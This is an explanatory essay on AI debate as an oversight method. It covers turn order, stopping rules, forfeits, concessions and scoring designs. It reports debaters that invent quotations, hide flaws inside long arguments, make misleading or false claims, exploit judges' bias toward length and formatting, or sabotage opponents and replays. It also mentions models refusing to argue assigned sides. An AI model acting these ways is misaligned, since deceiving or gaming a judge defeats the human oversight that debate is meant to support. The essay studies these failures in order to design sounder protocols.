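The full hearing favours the second side, and so does every debate with equal turns. If the first side gets three turns and the second gets two, the first side wins. Its extra argument is the weakest of the six, but it is worth 0.4, which is more than the second side's 0.3 lead after two turns each. If the second side had the extra turn instead, the judge would give the first side a probability of 0.31, which is the right verdict but too confident.

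The first side gains here only from its extra argument, not from opening and closing the debate. It could gain just as much by fitting two arguments into one turn, so limiting turns does little without also limiting words. When the sides answer each other's arguments, an extra turn also allows a reply, which helps most if the opponent has no turn left.

### When equal turns favour one side

Equal turns worked in that example because both sides had equally many arguments of similar strength. They can fail badly when one side's case takes longer to make. Kovařík and Carey prove that N turns each are enough in feature debate if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error can reach 1, the maximum. For some questions, the error averages 1/2 over all possible worlds, which is no better than always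 answering 0.5.

One of their examples is a question whose answer is yes only if several conditions all hold. Say a buyer wants to know whether all ten crates in a shipment are undamaged, and thinks each crate has an even chance of being so. In fact, all ten are undamaged. With five turns each, the honest debater can show the buyer five good crates while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The buyer's belief that all ten are undamaged rises from 0.1% to 3%, and the opponent wins without presenting any evidence. Nine turns each would only raise the belief to 50%. If the buyer thought undamaged crates were very rare, the belief would stay close to zero even after nine turns, so a single missing fact can make the outcome almost completely wrong.

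A debate over whether all the crates are undamaged would produce the right answer every time, even if the side arguing yes had ten turns and the side arguing no had one. If a crate is damaged, the side arguing no needs only one turn to show it, and ten turns about the other crates can't hide it.

Richer statements could also reduce the number of turns needed. Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make broad claims that the opponent can challenge. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. They keep narrowing the dispute until that one pixel can settle it.

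Their stalling example uses an objection that takes little effort to raise and much more to answer. They take a question whose true answer is yes and add an unlikely problem that would change the answer to no, along with an equally unlikely fix. Both the problem and the fix are real. The problem doesn't affect the judge's belief until someone mentions it. When the dishonest debater reveals it, the judge's belief that the answer is yes drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to present the fix. The passport objection and the expedited service in the holiday debate are such a pair.

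Each debater has then used one turn, but the dishonest one had no better use for it. If the honest debater needs m turns to make its case and the opponent raises d objections that each take k turns to answer, the honest debater needs m + dk turns. With three turns of evidence and two objections that each take two turns to answer, the total is seven, so two short objections are enough to stop the honest debater from finishing in a debate with five turns each.

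### How many rounds help in practice

In experiments, longer debates mostly haven't made judges more accurate, at least with models that weren't trained to win. They should have if such questions were common. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round and three. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but noted that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

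Elasky and colleagues ran a newer test on programming problems and visual puzzles. A proposer gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and both then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge decided whether the answer was correct, with or without seeing the speeches. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the verdicts with and without the speeches agreed 94–99% of the time, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening.

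In the other two pairings, debate didn't improve the judges' overall scores at any length, though the speeches seemed to make the judges check more of the work themselves. In a review of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model had done its own checking in 31% of cases with the speeches and 16% without them. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53% with the speeches and 25% without.

Two other experiments tried up to five rounds. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI models debated cases from a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules. Agreement with the benchmark's labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. Most of the gain came from the first round, and the final drop is small enough to be noise. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate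 for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had two models exchange feedback. Their final accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, with a single round. In longer exchanges, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop.

Extra turns seem to matter more once the debaters are optimised against the judge. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated several candidate responses and kept the most successful one. In settings where this produced answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, adding rounds reduced the exploitation.

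The training experiments of Kenton and colleagues support the same conclusion, but only for a weak judge. With their standard judge, Alice's rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs. They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with the rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with Alice's solution alone. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced solutions nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

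When Alice had no rebuttal, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem. Alice used her rebuttal to accuse Bob of misconduct, in bold type and capital letters, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. The gain could come from the longer debate or from Alice having the last word.

### More words in the same number of turns

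Many AI judges prefer longer text, so they can score a long turn higher than its arguments justify. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes 2023 work by Shen and colleagues on reward models, which score answers during training. These models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help.

Soumik (2026) measured the same preference in AI judges in *Judging the Judges*, using 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The preference score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

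| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Longer answer's win rate if there were no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% |

With 50 pairs, the last two scores are too close to zero to establish a preference either way. Four of the five judges also strongly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bold type to the same content in plain prose, which may help explain why debaters learn to use bold type.

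A judge can be right to prefer the longer text. A turn with two good arguments should count for more than a turn with one. When Soumik cut one answer short so that the longer one was more complete, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. According to one analysis cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Kenton and colleagues used word limits to stop Bob from winning by sheer length. They told the debaters to keep critiques and rebuttals short, and reduced the reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, so an equal word limit, like an equal number of turns, favours the side whose point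 is quicker to make.

### When the judge decides when to stop

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide when to end the debate. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. They wrote their opening statements simultaneously. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns, and the judge could end the debate whenever the judge's turn came. The 154 debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the judges were right 84% of the time.

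Michael and colleagues had first tried letting the debaters agree when to stop. Those debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of the case so far. In others, the debaters kept repeating the same dispute because they weren't sure they had settled it.

The judge's score rewarded both accuracy and brevity:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Here p is the probability that the judge finally assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at 90% confidence in an answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The debaters had no penalty for length, because a penalty might have led a debater who expected to lose to argue badly in order to end the debate sooner.

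The penalty doesn't tempt the judge to misreport. If the judge believes an answer with probability q but reports p, the expected loss compared with an honest report is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The length penalty cancels out because it is the same whatever the judge reports.

A judge should therefore continue only if the next round is likely to add more than 0.05 to the score. Michael and colleagues set the penalty at that level so that even a small gain in confidence near certainty would justify another round. A judge whose 90% confidence is accurate expects a score of −0.47, and at 92% this rises to −0.40, a gain of 0.07. Going from 50% to 52% adds only 0.001, and an undecided judge would have to reach about 63% to offset the penalty for one round. Each round between human debaters added about 0.09 before the penalty.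 Rounds between two copies of GPT-4 added almost nothing, and judges of those debates would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start.

Some judges ended the debate too soon. Of the wrong verdicts, only about 25 in all, a quarter (roughly six) came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, and another 8% (roughly two) came right after the judge had switched sides. Michael and colleagues don't say how many correct verdicts also came after one round, so it's hard to tell how much harm early stopping did. They suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind.

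A judge who can stop the debate at any point doesn't systematically favour either side if the judge's probabilities are accurate throughout. When such a judge stops at 80%, the chosen answer is right 80% of the time, whatever the reason for stopping. But judges in this experiment were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, and people who overreact to the latest argument can favour one side just by when they stop.

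In the belief-adjustment example, the judge's belief in A's answer rises to 0.75 after A speaks and falls to 0.375 after B replies. A wins after one statement if the judge can stop as soon as belief in either answer reaches 0.7, but B is ahead at the end of every round if the judge has to wait until both have spoken. Michael and colleagues used the second rule, which keeps the number of turns equal but gives B the last word in every debate longer than one round. They assigned the answers to A and B at random, so this shouldn't favour the true or false answer overall, but it could still raise B's win rate.

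Stopping early also hurts a debater who saves their best argument for last. If the second side in the worked example presents its arguments from weakest to strongest, the first side is at 62% after one round and 60% after two, and falls to 40% only after the third. A debater who doesn't know when the debate will end therefore has a reason to use strong arguments early and to avoid claims that the opponent may still get a chance to refute.

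A case that takes many turns to make is at a disadvantage even if the debater presents it well. The buyer with ten crates starts out 99.9% sure that at least one is damaged. Under the scoring rule, complete certainty would add only about 0.01 to the buyer's score, so the buyer should stop before the debaters have shown a single crate. This is sensible on average, since the buyer will nearly always be right, but the honest debater has no chance of winning if every crate is fine.

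Kovařík and Carey describe a rule for stopping a debate early without changing the winner. It assumes that the arguments are independent and that both debaters present their strongest ones first, so no later argument can be stronger than the same debater's previous one. The judge can stop once the trailing side can no longer catch up. In the worked example, the second side leads by 0.3 after two turns each. The first side's latest argument was worth 0.6, so its third could still reverse the result and the judge should continue. If the latest argument had been worth only 0.2, the lead would be 0.7 and the judge could safely stop. The guarantee no longer holds if a debater holds back a strong argument or if a late reply can undo an earlier argument.

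## Silence, concession and forfeits

A debater can also take fewer turns than the rules allow, because it gives up, refuses to argue or loses a turn to a software fault. It can also use every turn and still leave a point unanswered. The judge then has to work out what the silence means, and the experimenter has to decide who won.

### Four kinds of silence

In the holiday debate, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob's next turn could fail to rebut this in four ways. He might talk about beaches and ignore the passport, write that Alice is right, reply that he can't give travel advice, or reach a length limit mid-sentence.

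If Bob ignores the passport objection, that is weak evidence that he can't answer it, because he may have thought it trivial or needed the space for something else. An explicit concession is much stronger evidence, since Bob gains nothing by making it, but the judge has to check exactly what he conceded. Bob can accept that the passport is a problem and still recommend Bali for next month, whereas accepting that Alaska is the better choice ends the debate.

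A model's refusal to argue usually has more to do with its training than with the strength of its case. In one example from *InspireDebate* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was assigned to argue for abandoning marriage and replied that it couldn't provide such an argument. The paper attributes such refusals to safety training and calls them a key challenge for staging debates between open models. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one of them also a Llama model of that size, largely avoided the problem.

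A cut-off reply or a timeout is mostly evidence about the software, but technical failures can affect one side more than the other. If one answer takes longer to explain, the debater defending it will hit a length limit more often.

### How much a forfeit proves

Let w be the share of debates in which the wrong side forfeits and r the share in which the right side does. If the two debaters were equally likely to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

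probability that the opponent is right, given a forfeit = w / (w + r).

If wrong sides forfeit 10% of debates and right sides forfeit 4%, the probability that a side that forfeits is wrong is 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71. If the rates are equal, the probability is 0.5, and a forfeit is no evidence of which side is wrong.

The right side can also forfeit more often than the wrong side. Suppose the question is whether two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and they do. The debater arguing "yes" has to explain how the gas forms, which a safety-trained model might refuse to do, while the debater arguing "no" can simply say that the mixture is harmless. If right sides forfeit 10% of such debates and wrong sides 4%, the opponent of a silent debater is right only 29% of the time, so a rule that makes every forfeit a loss would reward the wrong answer in the other 71% of forfeited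 debates.

A judge who has already read some of the debate should weigh the forfeit together with the earlier arguments. Suppose the judge is 80% sure that Bob is right just before Bob falls silent. The odds in Alice's favour are then 1 to 4. With the original rates, the forfeit multiplies those odds by 10/4, or 2.5, making them 2.5 to 4. The probability that Alice is right is now 38%, so the judge should still side with Bob.

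Knowing why a debater fell silent also helps the judge. Crashes might account for 3 percentage points of both the 10% for wrong sides and the 4% for right sides, with deliberate surrenders making up the other 7 points and 1 point. The opponent would then be right half the time after a crash and 7 times out of 8 after a surrender. A judge who knows only that a turn is missing has to use the blended figure of 0.71, which is too high for crashes and too low for surrenders.

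### Published rates

No published experiment with two opposed AI debaters and a judge appears to report how often debaters forfeit or refuse, overall or separately for the correct and incorrect sides. The best substitute is data from AI models arguing with people.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had models argue for an assigned answer to a two-option question in a short text conversation with a person. The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when assigned the false answer, and in only 1 of 1,467 when assigned the true one. At these rates, a model that concedes was assigned the false answer 99% of the time. The researchers also counted conversations in which the model never really argued for its assigned answer, which only partly overlapped with the concessions. This happened in 5.4% of conversations on the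 false side and 1.5% on the true side, so when a model doesn't really argue for its answer, the other answer is right 78% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the question and the model. Nearly half of the models' concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day. The starter reaches half its day-10 size on day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the worst questions by then, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of false-side conversations on the questions that remained.

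Models arguing the false side also conceded more often when the person they were talking to initially disagreed with them (11.0% of conversations) than when the person agreed (2.6%). A debater always faces an opponent who disagrees, which might raise the concession rate, but that opponent is another model, and the person to convince is the judge.

Two other papers give rates for technical failures and very short replies in discussions where several models try to agree on an answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the software couldn't extract a valid answer from 764 of 99,744 replies, or 0.77%. The rate ranged from 0.02% for Claude Haiku to 2.05% for DeepSeek-R1. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), 1,412 of DeepSeek-R1's 6,247 replies were no longer than 100 characters, compared with 11 of Qwen3's 5,986. *CRAwDAD* suggests that these short replies help explain why DeepSeek-R1 was worse at persuading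 Qwen3, even when DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer. The questions were about causal reasoning, and a judge who took the short replies as a sign of a weak case would have mistaken a model's habits for evidence about that reasoning.

### When silence is bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to judge silence much more harshly. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that people who can prove good news will do so, and that others should therefore assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

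Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can prove the number at no cost but can't lie about it. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 would prove their number. The remaining products would average 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers should read silence as a 1.

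In debate, this means that a debater who leaves an objection unanswered probably had no good answer, provided they knew they could easily respond and had the knowledge, space and working connection to do so. If a fifth of sellers can't prove their product's quality, for reasons unrelated to that quality, buyers should value a silent seller's product at about 2.1, so a seller whose product is a 2 does better by staying silent. Similarly, if crashes were frequent, a debater with a poor case could stay silent and the judge might blame a crash.

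Real people are too trusting for the argument to work fully. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested it with a game much like the one above. One participant saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second, who then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Participants who saw the number revealed it when it was high and tended to hide it when it was low, even in some cases where, in theory, they should have revealed it. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

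Judges in AI debates may have the same trouble, because they would rarely get such feedback on questions whose answers nobody can check. Their task is also harder in one way: the participants could see at once that the other player had withheld the number, but a judge has to notice that Alice's third objection never got a reply.

### What courts do with silence

American courts treat silence in opposite ways depending on the type of case. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court held that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may tell the jury to count a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. The court regarded such comments as a penalty for using a constitutional right. Quoting an older decision, it added that innocent people may avoid the witness stand because they are timid or nervous. In the formula, this means r may be high as well as w.

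A civil defendant who never responds to a lawsuit can lose by default. The court then treats the plaintiff's factual claims as admitted, except for the amount of damages, but must still decide whether those facts justify a judgment. Under the federal rules, the court can set aside a default for good cause. Default judgments are needed because defendants could otherwise block lawsuits by ignoring them, whether or not absent defendants are usually in the wrong.

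An automatic loss for forfeiting in AI debate can be meant to keep debaters talking or to help find the right answer, and the two purposes call for different evidence. The penalty can be useful for keeping debaters talking even if forfeits are unrelated to which side is right, but it helps find the right answer only if debaters on the wrong side forfeit more often.

Lawyers also skip turns on purpose. In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a Tennessee murder case in which the defence lawyer had waived the closing argument at sentencing. The junior prosecutor had just given a low-key speech, and the waiver prevented the lead prosecutor, a very effective speaker, from giving a rebuttal. The jury still sentenced the defendant to death, but the Supreme Court let stand a state ruling that the waiver was a reasonable tactic.

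Bob could use the same tactic in an ABA debate if Alice's rebuttal depended on his having written a critique. He could stay silent whenever he thought the judge already doubted Alice's solution. The designer can prevent this by giving Alice her second turn even if Bob stays silent.

### When a dropped argument counts as conceded

Many competitive debating judges treat any argument the other side doesn't answer as conceded, and some AI researchers have copied this rule. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between ten models on policy questions. They told debaters in the prompts that "dropped arguments are considered conceded" and that the judge would discount a reply to an early argument if the debater first made that reply in the final speech.

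The rule forces debaters to engage with each other and saves the judge from assessing every claim from scratch. It also agrees with the theory of disclosure, as long as the opponent could have replied. Suppose a debater with room to reply leaves a sound point unanswered 60% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. Silence then makes the odds that the point is sound six times as high.

When the opponent has no turn left, both figures are 100%, so silence leaves the odds unchanged. Treating the point as conceded would give the last speaker credit for an argument the opponent had no chance to answer. In a two-round sequential debate, Bob can reply to all of Alice's points and Alice can reply to Bob's first points, but anything new in Bob's second turn would count as conceded. He can add as many such points as his word limit allows. A similar problem arises earlier in the debate if one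 side makes ten short points and the other has space to answer only four.

An AI judge may reward unanswered points even without being told to. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each of their 22 British Parliamentary debates three times. It chose the closing opposition, which speaks last, in 56 of the 66 verdicts, and never chose either opening team. Picking randomly among each debate's real winners would have given the closing opposition about 10 or 11 verdicts. Liang and colleagues suspect that when the arguments are similarly strong, the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody has refuted them. ChatGPT, an older and weaker model, chose the closing opposition 17 times when it analysed each debate speech by speech and dimension by dimension. The method may help, but the two results come from different models.

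In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, neither side had this advantage alone, because both wrote their final speeches without seeing the other's. But read literally, the rule would make each side concede everything new in the other's final speech. A better rule would count a point as conceded only if the opponent had a later turn with enough room to answer it. The judge would have to assess claims made in the last turn on their content or ignore them.

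### Conceding an objection that one could have fought

A rule from OpenAI comes close to this. *Writeup*, by Elizabeth Barnes (not the Barnes who compared experienced and lay judges), Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 experiments in which human debaters argued about physics puzzles. After both sides have argued, each debater raises objections to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. If any objections are challenged, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

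If the debate could have continued but nobody challenged an objection, the judge is told to assume that the conceded objection would more likely than not have proved valid if the debaters had argued over it. The judge is also told to assume that the debaters raised every obvious valid objection. These instructions don't apply if the debate ended only because it reached its maximum number of rounds, since the debaters then had no chance to say more.

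A concession under these rules is informative because challenging an objection can lower a debater's chance of winning. Say Bob thinks he has a 60% chance of winning the debate if he concedes an objection and a 30% chance of winning a dispute over it. He should concede, and the judge can infer that he expected to do badly in that dispute. If challenging could never hurt his chances, Bob would challenge every objection and the judge would learn nothing from his challenges.

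An opponent's silence does not show that an argument is correct if the argument is too large to check, because any error may be too hard to find. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could exploit the assumption that an argument is correct if nobody points out a flaw in it. The debater makes up a very long argument with a small error somewhere. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, in which case the judge accepts the argument.

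It also fails when both sides share a mistake. The judge is supposed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so accept any claim they agree on. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption won't always hold, but argue that the rules only need to make honesty the best strategy against a dishonest opponent. However, two copies of one model may sincerely agree on something false.

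Finally, debaters have to judge their own chances well, and the models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment did not. They privately put their chance of winning at 73% on average after their opening speeches and 83% after their final ones. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance at 75% or higher. When each model debated a copy of itself and knew that its chance was exactly 50%, the average estimate still rose from 50% to 57%. Debaters like these would challenge objections that they ought to concede. They would also rarely resign, although the idealised debate of 2018 requires a debater to do so once it has nothing useful left to add.

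### Forbidding debaters to concede

Other experimenters have banned concessions, as the prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. They worried that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and defend it in different words. That would in effect be a concession, but the judge might not recognise it.

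A ban on conceding keeps the debates comparable and ensures that the judge hears a case for both answers. It also suppresses what may be the most reliable signal a debater can give. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, a model that conceded was almost always defending a falsehood. A model that can't concede has to fill its turns with something else. GPT-5, which never conceded, made misleading statements in 84% of its conversations on the false side, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Both models made outright false statements in nearly all of these conversations. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that conceding less leads a model to mislead more.

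The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It assigns each debater an answer to defend but tells it to adopt the opponent's valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion. This lets a debater on the wrong side admit it, but a debater on the right side may give in to a confident opponent, as the stronger models did in the group discussions studied by Xu and colleagues.

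In training, instructions about conceding may matter less than the reward. A debater that resigns in a zero-sum debate gets nothing, while one that keeps arguing has some chance of fooling the judge, so training will tend to eliminate concessions. A designer who wanted to keep concessions could reward them. If resigning earned 0.2 and left 0.8 for the opponent, a debater would do best to resign whenever its chance of winning was below 20%. But this would also slightly reduce the penalty for starting with a wrong answer, and overconfident debaters would seldom resign.

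### Who wins when a turn is missing

When a debater's turn is empty, an experimenter has four main options: declare a loss for that debater, discard the debate, rerun it, or have the judge decide from the transcript as it stands.

An **automatic loss** is simple and punishes every kind of failure equally. On the website DebateArt, a user who misses the deadline for an argument automatically forfeits that round. In *ChessArena* (2025), where language models play chess and a forfeit loses the whole game, GPT-4.1 lost 38 fast games in which it didn't get a list of legal moves. It forfeited 34 of them by failing to produce acceptable moves, and the other four ended in checkmate. With the list, it forfeited 12 of its 44 lost games. Debate results could similarly end up measuring which model follows the required format.

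In training, an automatic loss for silence teaches debaters to always write something, which is usually desirable, but it might also teach them to make their opponent fail to respond. A debater could steer the discussion towards details that trigger the other model's safety training, or write so much that the transcript exceeds the other model's limits.

Liang and colleagues excluded DebateArt debates with forfeited turns, as well as those with very short speeches, which might effectively be forfeits. This was reasonable for their purpose of testing whether AI judges can pick the winner of a complete debate. It is riskier for measuring whether debate favours the truth, because wrong sides may forfeit more often, and exclusion would then discard some of the wrong sides' failures.

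Jones and colleagues show how much a few concessions can affect a result. In the sample they used to compare true and false claims, models were 0.55 log-odds more persuasive when arguing for the truth (p = 0.011). Removing 12 of the 677 conversations because they contained concessions reduced this to 0.43 (p = 0.053). They regard the lower figure as a minimum, because models may have conceded specifically to people they could not have persuaded.

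Excluding forfeited debates also means that training never penalises silence. A model that loses a debate becomes less likely to argue the same way again, but a forfeit has no effect, so a debater that often gets the weaker side could gradually learn to say nothing.

Replaying the debate is the fairest remedy for a random fault, but it gives a second chance to any debater that can cause a fault on purpose. Suppose a debater wins half its debates and can tell partway through whether it is losing. If it breaks off every losing debate once and gets a replay, it wins 75% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). To prevent this, the experimenter can allow a replay only when the logs show an outside cause, much as a court requires good cause before setting aside a default. Rerunning only the missing turn, with the earlier statements unchanged, also reduces the debater's chance of getting a better result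 by luck. Replay rarely helps with refusals, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again.

If the judge considers only what was said, a debater who misses a turn loses only what that turn would have added, though this can be enough to reverse the verdict when the sides are close. The effect depends on the speaking position. If Bob's last turn fails in a sequential debate, Alice gets the last word without having earned it. If Alice's opening fails, Bob can't read her statement before he writes.

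The judge should also know why the turn is missing. *From Debate to Decision* handled unreadable replies by treating the model as having no preference among the possible answers, so the failure didn't count as evidence for any of them. A judge can do much the same after reading a note that a technical fault caused the gap.

The choice matters more as forfeits become more common. Suppose exactly one side forfeits in 14% of debates, and the judge is right in 80% of the others.

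| How the experimenter scores forfeits | Accuracy if wrong sides forfeit 10% and right sides 4% | Accuracy if the rates are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic loss | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| Exclusion | 80% of the remaining debates | 80% of the remaining debates |
| Replay, if replayed debates resemble the others | 80% | 80% |

Excluding forfeits gives the same figure in both columns, so a reader can't tell from it whether debaters were abandoning true answers or false ones. Publishing the number of forfeits by cause, side and speaking position would show which, and would take almost no extra work.

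None of these options requires the experimenter to treat the surviving debater as right. Elasky and colleagues had their judge rule on each debater separately, so both could be correct or both incorrect. In one programming debate, the judge rejected both. With separate verdicts, a debater that falls silent can lose its reward without its opponent being rewarded for an untested answer.

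## Debate designs that treat both sides alike

One debater may have the better seat even when nobody misses a turn. A designer can balance the seats over many debates or change the rules so that neither seat is better. The table shows how six designs handle three of the four influences. All six give both debaters the same number of turns, which is the fourth influence.

| Design | Seeing the opponent's statement first | Last word | Display order | Main cost |
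|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random speaking order | Evens out over many debates | Evens out over many debates | Evens out over many debates | Each debate stays lopsided |
| Every debate in both orders | Evens out on each question | Evens out on each question | Evens out on each question | Twice as many debates |
| Simultaneous turns | Gone | Neither side can answer the other's final statement | Remains | Replies come a round late |
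| Sealed submission | Remains | Remains | Remains | A live judge has to wait |
| Alternating who leads (ABBA) | Evens out if the number of rounds is even | One side still has it | Evens out if the number of rounds is even | Consecutive turns merge into one |
| Arguing and objecting at once, then narrowing | Gone within each round | Neither side can answer the other's final objections | Remains | The verdict rests on one small claim |

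### Random order and both orders

Drawing lots for the speaking order is easy, and over many debates it gives the true answer the better position half the time. In any single debate, though, one side still has the worse position. Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2008), in *Psychological Pressure in Competitive Environments*, made this point about penalty shootouts in football, where two teams take turns to kick after a drawn match. They argued that the result can be unfair even if the coin toss was fair, and that only simultaneous play would solve this.

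A random draw should set the speaking order directly instead of letting the winner choose it. In football penalty shootouts, the team that wins the toss has chosen the kicking order since 2003. According to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Euro 2020*, about 56% of captains chose to kick first, and the teams that won the toss won roughly 60% of the shootouts. The 60% figure comes from only 96 shootouts, but it suggests that having the choice can be an advantage even when neither position is better for everyone. The debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* had a similar complication, because the opener chose which stance to defend.

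Running every debate in both orders puts each answer in both seats on the same question. It also provides the reversal test that Kovařík and Carey proposed. If the judge gives probabilities, the experimenter can combine the probabilities from the two debates into one verdict, as with a display swap. Combining them works well only if the better seat helps both sides about equally.

Neither method removes the reason to save a dubious claim for the last turn. A debater that speaks second in half of its training debates can still learn to do this whenever it speaks second.

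### Simultaneous turns

When debaters write simultaneously, neither can tailor a statement to what the other is writing in that round. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a round as two simultaneous messages and note that this also covers turn-taking, because the debaters can alternate sending empty messages.

The drawback of simultaneous turns is that they leave more statements unanswered. In a three-round debate, two of the six statements go unanswered, compared with one when the debaters speak in sequence. A dishonest debater therefore always gets a final statement that nobody can answer, instead of half the time under a random sequential order. The honest debater gets the same opportunity, so the contest is fair, but it is not necessarily better at finding the truth. That depends on whether an unanswered statement helps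 a dishonest debater more than an honest one. A ban on new arguments in the last round would reduce the problem for both sides.

Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, after their 2025 experiment had pointed to an advantage for the second speaker. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the researchers swapped the display order to control for its effect. Simultaneous turns had little downside, since Kenton and colleagues had found that they caused no significant loss of accuracy.

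Other researchers have combined simultaneous and sequential speeches. Elasky and colleagues used a sequential opening followed by simultaneous speeches. Michael and colleagues began with a simultaneous round and then had the debaters take turns, so B could read A's latest speech before replying in every round after the first.

### Sealed submission

Michael and colleagues also noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write. A judge watching the speeches arrive could have used the delay as a clue, so the platform showed neither speech until both were submitted.

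If the dishonest debater is slower 65% of the time, a judge who ignored the arguments and picked the faster debater would be right in 65% of single-round debates. That would make debate look more informative than it is, and the clue would disappear once debaters learned to wait before submitting.

Sealing the speeches from the judge removes none of the four influences. To remove them, the platform would have to seal the speeches from the opponent too, which amounts to simultaneous turns. Sealing them from the judge means some waiting for a live judge and has no downside when an AI judge reads a finished transcript. That transcript should leave out timestamps and any record of how long each model spent reasoning.

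### Alternating who leads

A designer can have Alice and Bob take turns opening rounds, so that two rounds run Alice, Bob, Bob, Alice (ABBA). Policy debate does something similar. The negative speaks twice in a row halfway through, then goes first in each remaining pair of speeches.

Most of the evidence on ABBA comes from penalty shootouts. Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta found that the team kicking first won 60.5% of 129 shootouts in which a coin toss had fixed the order. They attributed this to the pressure of catching up, since most kicks score and the second team therefore usually kicks while behind. Later studies disagree about whether kicking first gives any advantage.

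A comment on their paper, also called *Psychological pressure in competitive environments*, covered the entire history of six competitions and could not reproduce the result. Rudi, Olivares and Shetty (2020), in *Ordering sequential competitions to reduce order relevance*, found a smaller advantage in a larger sample. Pipke (2025), in *No Evidence of First-Mover Advantage in a Large Sample of Penalty Shootouts*, found none in the largest sample so far. van Ours and van Tuijl (2026), in *Performing under Pressure*, found an advantage in Dutch cup matches up to 2007 but no significant one since. The last column of the table, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the win rate that each sample had an 80% chance of detecting.

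| Sample | Shootouts | Won by the team kicking first | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta | 129 | 60.5% | 62% |
| *Psychological pressure in competitive environments*, the comment | 262 | 53.4% | 59% |
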